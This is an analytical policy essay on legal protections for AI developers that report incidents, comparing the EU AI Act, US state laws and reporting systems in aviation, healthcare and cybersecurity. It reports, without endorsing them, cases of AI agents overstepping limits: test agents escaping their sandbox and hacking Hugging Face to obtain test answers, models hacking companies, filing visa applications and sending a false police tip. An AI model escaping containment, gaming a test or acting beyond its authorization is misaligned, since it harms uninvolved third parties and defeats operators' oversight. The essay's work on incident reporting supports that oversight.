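# Legal safe harbor for organizations that report AI incidents

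## What must AI companies report today, and what protection do they get?

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects an organization from a specified consequence, such as a fine or a lawsuit, if it meets the rule's conditions. A safe harbor for AI reporting would give this protection to organizations that report AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. It could also cover near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not.

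The case for a safe harbor starts with the developer, which usually holds an AI system's logs and often learns of a failure before anyone outside the company. Regulators, other developers and the people at risk would benefit from a prompt and frank account, but such an account records what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could find that record as valuable as a safety engineer would. The company's lawyers know this, so they have a reason to advise a report with little detail, a late report or none.

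### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed a significant breach of its systems and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was running an internal test of how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have told them to.

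OpenAI also notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of the most capable models. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

Other disclosures that year went less well. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic itself told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. This was one of several unintended actions the company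 disclosed in October.

These cases show that companies report late, but not that fear of liability is the reason. In its apology to Australia, OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect the tip until late September, so no legal protection would have made it report the tip before then.

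### Three kinds of protection

Arguments about safe harbor often merge three rules with quite different effects. It helps to ask what each would have changed for OpenAI.

- Report protection limits the use or release of the report itself and leaves liability for the underlying event intact. Hugging Face could still have sued and the AI Office could still have investigated, but under a strong version neither could have used OpenAI's report as evidence. They would have had to build a case from logs, testimony and Hugging Face's own records. OpenAI would probably have gained less than this suggests, because it also published its account, and a rule that covers a confidential filing would not normally reach a public statement.
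- Penalty relief is a regulator's waiver or reduction of sanctions for conduct that the organization reported. It would have lowered any fine for lapses in containment that the report brought to light. Hugging Face's claim for its losses would have stood.
- Liability immunity bars lawsuits by injured people over the underlying event. It removes tort liability, the duty to compensate people harmed by one's wrongful conduct or defective product. Hugging Face had no part in the test and would have had to absorb its own losses.

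How much liability OpenAI faced is uncertain. Fischer and Presta write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack, because the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intentional unauthorized access. That is a fair point about the statute, but it does not rule out tort liability, because an ordinary negligence claim does not require intent.

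### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. One covers high-risk AI systems, which include remote biometric identification systems and AI components in regulated products. Under *Article 73*, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A "serious incident" means death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

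The provider may send an incomplete report and fill it in later. After reporting, it must investigate without delay, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Article 73 has a start date of August 2, 2026, but it has little to apply to for now. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 27, postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not mention Article 73, but because the reporting duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, the natural reading is that it does not apply until the classification rules do. Once those rules apply, many developers that build a system on their own general-purpose model will report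 to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

The relevant duty for OpenAI is in Article 55, which covers what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article doesn't specify a number of days. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines in days, which mostly match those in Article 73. The chapter is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show compliance.

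| Event | Article 73: latest first report | Code of Practice: latest first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

A company worried about its legal exposure will probably care more about the contents of its reports than the deadline, because they cover much of what a plaintiff's expert would ask. The first report under the Code must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the available evidence of the model's involvement, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including any failure of the developer's own safeguards, and any related patterns from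 monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

Developers get rather little protection in return. Signatories to the Code recognize that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the Code is voluntary and this wording appears only in a recital, part of its explanatory preamble. A regulator or court can still draw its own conclusions from the facts in a report. The lawyers at act legal doubt how far the principle will hold in practice, though they compare it to data-breach notification under EU privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions.

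The reports themselves also get some protection. The AI Office must handle what it receives under the Code according to Article 78, the Act's confidentiality article. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office may use information it gathers through its new investigative powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the Act, but those purposes include fining the company.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act, which governs fines on providers of high-risk systems among others, requires authorities setting a fine to consider how the infringement came to their attention, and in particular whether the company notified them of it. This is a mild form of penalty relief, since it doesn't guarantee a lower fine. It also refers to notifying an infringement rather than an incident, and a company can report that its system hurt someone without admitting that it broke the law.

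Fines on developers of general-purpose models come under a different provision, *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, which caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article, as adopted in 2024, lists as factors the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the company has made. It does not list self-notification. The Commission could presumably still give credit for it, but OpenAI had no provision to rely on when it decided what to tell the AI Office.

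A company can be fined for failing to report an incident, but reporting one does not give it immunity. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns clients that affected users may also bring civil claims.

### The AI Office investigation

The AI Office has held enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology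 chief, confirmed on October 14 that the Office had sent such requests but did not name the recipients.

Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI informed the regulator and then became one of its first targets. I would not call this a penalty for reporting, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public and the Office complained that the companies had given it too little information.

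Whether OpenAI had to report the breach is in dispute. Fischer and Presta observe that it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be.

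The other argument is that the models were still being tested, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say the EU AI Act's research exemption covers testing. *Recital 115* of the Act, however, describes a duty to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals guide interpretation and create no duties on their own, but this one makes a blanket exemption for testing hard to defend.

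This uncertainty has already affected reporting. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. When the threshold is this unclear, reporting is in effect voluntary, and current protections give companies little reason to report.

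### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must report it within 24 hours of discovering it.

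The definition covers four kinds of incident. Three require harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after the developer loses control of one, and catastrophe, which the statute defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

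Arnold and Llerena worked through that last branch for the Hugging Face breach and concluded that it arguably did not apply:

- On deception, the agents did get around restrictions and use stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts in July did not settle whether they had tried to hide it.
- The evaluation exemption probably would not have excused OpenAI. The test aimed to elicit hacking skill in a closed environment, and nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company.
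- Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to meet. The financial damage was limited, nobody was hurt, and the distance from this event to mass casualties is long.

They object more broadly that a developer often cannot know whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the event signals greater danger, until somebody has investigated. The statute requires a report only once those findings have been made, although the report ought to prompt the investigation. Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found that no breakout so far had clearly met the reporting threshold.

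When the duty applies, the developer must report little more than the date and a brief summary, far less than the European Code requires. SB 53 as enacted in 2025 also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. This protects the report only narrowly. A journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer cannot get it with a records request, but the exemption does not stop the state from acting on it or a court from ordering the developer to produce its own documents. The statute offers no relief from penalties for the reported conduct and no immunity from lawsuits over it, and its whistleblower rules protect employees, not the company.

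Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that fines under SB 53 reach $1 million per violation. The law's heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue for the year. If a report could help a plaintiff win a much larger sum, the fine does little to discourage a company from reading an ambiguous definition narrowly. Arnold and Llerena see a related problem with voluntary disclosure, because companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that don't.

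New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition, so an event like the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts under these laws. Arnold and Llerena complain that confidentiality rules in some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, and they worry that findings important to national security could sit unread in an Illinois state agency.

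### Federal law

No federal statute generally requires AI developers to report dangerous model behavior. Merken and Scarcella list the general rules that can apply instead. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks, as do federal statutes in sectors such as healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems. A developer that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there was no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm.

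The White House tried to change this in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force on advanced AI, told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage promptly. Its leaders then warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification. They assigned Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to build a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar events. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The demand therefore rests on political pressure, which may be considerable, and came with no stated protection for companies that comply.

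The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. As Hoefer describes the document, a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and this undermines the rules or safeguards that its operator relies on to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. Cases in which an outside attacker directed the agent mainly fall outside this category. A control near miss stops short of an incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

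The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both clearly fit this definition. It is the most useful one in American law, but the document that contains it doesn't require anyone to report. State laws do require reporting, but the category of incidents they cover may not include any breakout known so far.

The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze root causes and write after-action reports. They provide channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the government. A developer that follows this guidance in full will have written a detailed, dated account of its own failure, and voluntary guidance cannot by itself keep that account out of court or reduce a fine.

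## Have reporting protections worked in aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity?

For at least a decade, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity have all protected people or companies that report problems. Aviation has collected a great many reports this way, but in all three fields there is much less evidence that the protections have made anyone safer. The protections are also narrower than "safe harbor" suggests, since none of the six programs below stops injured people from suing over the underlying event.

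| Program | Who benefits | Kind of protection | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (US, 1976) | Mostly individual pilots and staff | Report protection, penalty relief | Inadvertent violation, report within 10 days, no crime or accident |
| Voluntary disclosure to the aviation regulator (US) | Airlines and other regulated companies | Penalty relief | Disclosure before the regulator finds out, and a lasting fix |
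| Regulation 376/2014 (EU) | Mostly aviation employees | Report protection, penalty relief | No wilful misconduct or gross negligence |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (US, 2005) | Hospitals and other providers | Report protection | Material prepared for a patient safety organization and sent to it |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (US, 2015) | Companies that share threat data | Report protection, immunity for the act of sharing | Removal of personal information |
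| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (US, 2022) | Companies with a duty to report | Report protection | A report filed as the law requires |

### NASA's reporting system

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

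The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a voluntary reporting program the following year. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA asked NASA to run the program because it recognized that its enforcement role would make pilots distrust it. NASA began taking reports in April 1976.

The current procedure is in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a guidance document:

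1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form describing an incident or hazard. A strip on the form carries the sender's identity.
2. NASA screens the report. It refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the federal crash investigators, with the names still attached.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the sender as a receipt. Except for crimes and accidents, it keeps no copy, and its staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
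4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. It publishes selected reports in a public database and a newsletter.

People who submit reports get two protections, the first of which covers the reports themselves. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports, and a regulation bars it from using them, or anything derived from them, in enforcement. The guidance records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

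The second is penalty relief, which applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if they can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known of it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found another violation by the same person in the previous five years.

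NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million.

Pilots evidently trust the system, but its effect on safety is much harder to establish. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reported that NASA described its 2023 report numbers as a sign of "a healthy safety culture". The growth could also reflect more flights, online filing, or airlines forwarding copies of reports from their internal systems, which the FAA allows. NASA has better evidence that regulators used the reports. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, and its data contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.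 But aircraft, training and navigation all improved over the same 50 years, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

Generous terms may also matter less than people who report incidents tend to think. When the FAA moved to narrow the original waiver in 1979, aviation groups told Congress that removing immunity would harm safety. Nearly all of the 2.3 million reports were filed after that.

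The analogy between aviation and AI is weakest in whom the protection covers. The aviation waiver mainly protects an individual's license, and it does not stop a passenger from suing the pilot or the airline. An AI company worried about a negligence claim would gain nothing from a similar waiver, though its engineers might.

Two other features of the aviation system transfer poorly to AI. Its waiver excludes accidents, so it mostly receives reports of near misses, whereas in several of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026, agents had already broken into someone else's systems. Anonymity is also easier to preserve among hundreds of thousands of pilots than among the handful of companies that could report a breakout by a frontier model.

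### Rules for airlines and their employees

The FAA's voluntary disclosure program is a closer match because it is for companies. An airline, repair station or manufacturer that discovers it has broken a rule can tell the FAA, which then closes the case with a letter of correction instead of a fine. The company must report the violation before the FAA learns of it from another source. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the company must stop it at once and make a comprehensive fix that the FAA accepts. The program has no effect on lawsuits.

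The program's conditions were strict enough, but in a case involving Southwest Airlines, the FAA did not check that the airline was meeting them. In March 2007 Southwest told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks, and said it had stopped flying them. But it kept flying some of them for days, and the FAA supervisor who oversaw its maintenance let it. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year.

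EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and other aviation staff to report within 72 hours any event that may pose a significant safety risk. Their organization then has another 72 hours to notify the authorities. Staff can report lesser events voluntarily.

The regulation combines this duty with just culture, a policy that spares honest mistakes from punishment but not recklessness or intentional wrongdoing:

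- Authorities and organizations may not use the reports to attribute blame or liability.
- Authorities may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only because of a report, although national criminal law still applies.
- Employers may not penalize staff over what they report.
- Wilful misconduct loses the protection, and so does a serious disregard of an obvious risk that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

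Most of these safeguards protect employees, so they do less for a company that fears a lawsuit. But they show that one law can both require reports and protect them, which the EU AI Act does only to a small extent. Nobody seems to have separated the regulation's effect on safety from the effects of everything else European aviation does.

### Patient safety

Injured patients often sue hospitals, so healthcare is a better test of whether protection from plaintiffs makes organizations more candid. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send accounts of errors, and their analysis of them, to a patient safety organization. This outside body, which cannot be a regulator, studies errors and advises on preventing them. Material that a hospital prepares for this purpose and sends to the organization becomes privileged. The hospital remains liable for the injury, but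 with limited exceptions, plaintiffs cannot obtain the privileged material by subpoena or in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

The privilege does not cover medical records, billing and discharge information, or other original records, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Without that exclusion, a hospital could hide evidence of an error by sending the patient's chart to its patient safety organization. The patient can use the chart to prove the case but cannot get the hospital's frank analysis of what went wrong. A similar rule for AI would presumably let plaintiffs obtain a developer's logs but not its analysis of them.

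Courts have disagreed about whether the federal privilege covers reports that state law requires hospitals to create. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that it did not, though it softened that position two years later. Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), even though the hospital had placed its reports in its patient safety system. An Illinois appeals court, however, upheld the privilege for a hospital's incident reports in *Daley v. Teruel* (2018). AI developers could face the same problem under the state reporting laws, so a federal privilege would have to specify whether it covers a document that also satisfies a state's rule.

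Uncertainty over the legal protections has weakened the patient safety organization program. A 2019 inspector general study found that more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, but about a quarter had trouble with uncertainty over the protections. In the 2025 review, some hospitals still did not trust the privilege to hold up in a lawsuit, and some stayed out of the program for that reason. That review drew on interviews with only five patient safety organizations, four hospitals and a few experts, so it is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

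The national database, meant to pool the lessons, has fared worse. Between 3 and 13 patient safety organizations contributed to it each year from 2010 to 2022. It received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one patient safety organization told the inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Hospitals feared that the department, which also runs Medicare, would punish them for what they shared, even though a contractor removes identities before the department sees anything. Participation also suffered because many organizations used incompatible data formats and found the database's analysis too general to justify contributing.

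The inspector general has also measured how much patient harm goes unrecorded. It reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. In a follow-up survey, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. The hospitals had not recorded 49% of the events in any incident reporting or surveillance system, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

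Most of these hospitals said they worked with a patient safety organization, so they had a privileged place to send reports. In many of the cases that hospitals missed, staff did not consider the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* does not list fear of lawsuits among the main reasons events went unrecorded. A privilege can't help with an event that nobody has recognized as reportable. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and made improvements after even fewer.

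Legal duties to report did not work much better. Hospitals had recorded 94 of the events, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The sample is small, but it suggests that a mandate alone may not bring incidents to light.

Patient harm has barely declined. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008, the year patient safety organizations began operating, and 25% did in 2018. Detection may have improved, since hospitals missed 86% of harm events in the inspector general's 2012 report and 49% more recently (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*). But without a comparison group of hospitals that lacked the privilege, it is hard to credit the 2005 act with the change.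 Individual patient safety organizations have helped their members, and some studies support particular methods, but little research has examined whether the program as a whole has made patients safer.

### Cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious website or a new intrusion technique, with the government or with each other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the act bars lawsuits against companies for sharing this information, or for monitoring their own systems, in the ways it permits. It also exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from federal and state disclosure laws. Companies must remove personal information before they share.

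Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the act also limits how regulators can use shared information and limits the loss of legal privilege. Regulators may not use what a company shares to take enforcement action against its lawful activities. The word "lawful" narrows this protection considerably, because it does not cover a company's breach of a security rule.

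These protections cover the sharing of information, not the failure that let the attackers in. If a company ignored a known flaw, its customers can still sue over the breach, and a regulator can still investigate using evidence from other sources. In the Hugging Face case, the act would probably have covered a description of the agents' techniques. It would have done little to protect an explanation of why OpenAI's test environment failed to contain them, which other developers need most. The act doesn't specifically address AI, but Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for sharing threat intelligence, thinks its definitions could cover much of what is needed.

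The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 deals with incidents that have already happened. It directs companies in critical sectors to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The protections attach to the report:

- Neither the report nor a document created solely to prepare it can serve as evidence or be subject to discovery.
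- Regulators generally may not base enforcement on information that they obtained only through the report.
- Nobody can sue a company merely for filing one.

Plaintiffs can still obtain the company's logs, emails and any investigation it carried out for another purpose, and they can still sue over the breach itself. Of the six programs, this is the closest fit for a frontier developer, because it protects an organization that must report and still lets injured people sue. It is too new to show whether it works. The duty to report depends on an implementing rule, which the agency did not propose until 2024.

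### What happened when the 2015 act lapsed

Lapses in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allow a before-and-after test, which is rare in this area. The act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, for four days. Companies could still share information during a lapse, but without the act's protections for new exchanges (Mayer Brown, 2025). If companies share because of legal protection, they should have shared less during the lapses.

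In the CyberScoop opinion piece *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, Michael Centrella of the security company SecurityScorecard wrote that the volume of threat indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. Centrella attributed the figure to preliminary data from industry groups and federal partners, but did not name them or link to the data.

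People who run sharing groups, however, saw little change. Errol Weiss, security chief of the healthcare industry's group, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Daniel had not seen "too much change" either, but that he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Both were describing groups with established members, where a drop in sharing is least likely to show up.

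Even a confirmed 70% fall would be hard to interpret. The first lapse coincided with a federal government shutdown, and the government's automated sharing program mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, so volume could have dropped because federal staff were furloughed. The second lapse was too short to reveal much.

Companies may also have expected Congress to protect them retroactively, as it did in February. The renewal applied from September 30, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. There seems to be no public count of sharing before, during and after the lapses, so the lapses provide no good evidence that sharing collapsed and can't show that the protections are unnecessary.

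A stopgap funding bill later moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). As of November 23, Congress had not renewed the act beyond that date (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for 10 years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal unless it includes limits on government pressure over online speech. A company that shares threat data in the first week of December therefore keeps its protection for that data, but has no assurance of protection for data it shares after December 11.

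## What protection has been proposed for AI developers?

Proposals to protect AI developers, none of which is in force, differ most in what a company must do to qualify. The narrower ones would protect companies that report incidents. The broader ones would offer relief from lawsuits or state laws to companies that publish documents, pass an inspection or cooperate with the federal government, even if those companies never report an incident.

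| Proposal | Condition | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot safe harbor for incident reports (2026) | Early, candid report | Undecided | Policy recommendation |
| Confidential reporting hub (2025) | Voluntary report | Report protection | Policy recommendation |
| White House "regulatory flexibility" (2026) | Voluntary report in good faith | Penalty relief | Recommendation to agencies |
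| Federal reporting bills (2026) | Mandatory report | Apparently none for the report | Not enacted |
| RISE Act (2025) | Published documentation | Liability immunity | Not enacted |
| Private certification (2025) | Certificate from a licensed body | Liability immunity or a weaker defense | Did not pass in California in 2025 |
| Company requests (since 2025) | Cooperation with the federal government | Preemption, sometimes tort relief | Partly taken up in bills |

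### GovAI's pilot

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, responds directly to the Hugging Face breach. GovAI, a nonprofit research group, recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbor arrangements to encourage candid, early reporting. This is one of seven recommendations, and the other six would mostly add to a developer's duties:

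- Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Developers would have to preserve specified data, and it would become easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever ran it.
- Developers would have to plan fixes. Someone would check that they made them and share the lessons across the industry.

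These rules would have clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and the EU does not require an independent investigation. OpenAI allowed one, but GovAI found that the limited scope of the voluntary investigations into recent incidents left important questions unanswered.

Keeping a developer's report out of court would deprive injured people of less evidence if the developer also had to preserve its logs and let an investigator examine them. The developer would then worry about the investigator's findings instead of its own report. American aviation law addresses this concern by barring federal crash investigators' conclusions about the cause from damages suits, though courts generally admit their factual findings.

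The recommendation's main weakness is that it is too general. It does not specify which consequence a developer would avoid or what conduct would forfeit the protection. The type of consequence affects who could run a pilot, because a regulator can waive its own fines by announcing a policy, but keeping a report out of private lawsuits generally takes a statute. Reports made during the pilot would also need protection after it ended, because a lawyer would be unlikely to advise a frank report if a plaintiff could later demand it.

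It would also be hard to tell from a pilot whether the protection works. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a handful of extra reports could result from more containment failures as easily as from greater openness.

### Confidentiality, anonymity and incentives

Earlier proposals from research institutes relied less on legal protection. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended combining mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports and reports from the public. All would go to an independent outside body, and a separate agency would investigate significant incidents. Dixon and Frase rely mainly on compulsion, partly because they found gaps in healthcare's voluntary reports, and none of their headline recommendations is a legal shield for the company. A company could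 still comply by reporting as little as the law allows.

Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides, and explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* why one system may not be enough. They distinguish between learning from incidents and holding someone accountable for them. Systems that pursue both goals are rare, because the goals tend to call for opposite designs. A voluntary channel to a regulator will fail if fear of fines deters the people who would use it. They suggest that policymakers could build separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for companies alongside public reporting that can trigger audits.

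With separate reporting channels, a frontier developer might send its engineers' full analysis to a body with no power to fine, and a short mandatory notice to the regulator. But the regulator would learn from the notice that something had happened, and could then demand the full analysis. Separate channels therefore need at least a rule that stops the regulator from obtaining the analysis through the other body.

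In January 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a voluntary channel for reporting AI incidents. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto recommended that Congress create a national hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not regulate. Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and affected people could report incidents to the hub. The form would require very little information but accept as much as possible, and contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Robusto wanted legislation to guarantee confidentiality, arguing that databases without such a guarantee mostly collect incidents that the media have already covered.

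The memo's proposal was modeled partly on NASA's aviation reporting system, but it left out that system's waiver of penalties. It addresses companies' fear of leaking sensitive information more than their fear of lawsuits. Robusto also proposed protecting employees from retaliation if they report credible dangers, which could reveal incidents that their employers would prefer to keep quiet. Congress has not created the hub.

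The think tank IAPS went further in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which recommends safe harbors from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This could mean only that nobody could sue a company for filing a report or for what it disclosed in one. It could also mean that a company could escape liability for an incident by reporting it, which would be a far larger concession. A statute would have to specify which protection applies.

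IAPS also suggests a financial incentive for companies that join a voluntary framework. Each developer would pay a sum in advance, much like a bond, and get it back in stages if it took part in good faith. Unlike any safe harbor, this takes nothing from injured people. But someone must judge good faith, and the sum would have to be large to influence a company facing a much larger lawsuit.

Gold Eagle is a federal initiative through which companies voluntarily share newly discovered vulnerabilities and information about model behavior. The think tank FDD (2026) warned in July that companies would hesitate to share if doing so exposed them to liability, antitrust problems or reputational damage. It pointed to the 2015 cybersecurity law as a precedent, though that law's protection is narrow.

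### The White House's 12 months of flexibility

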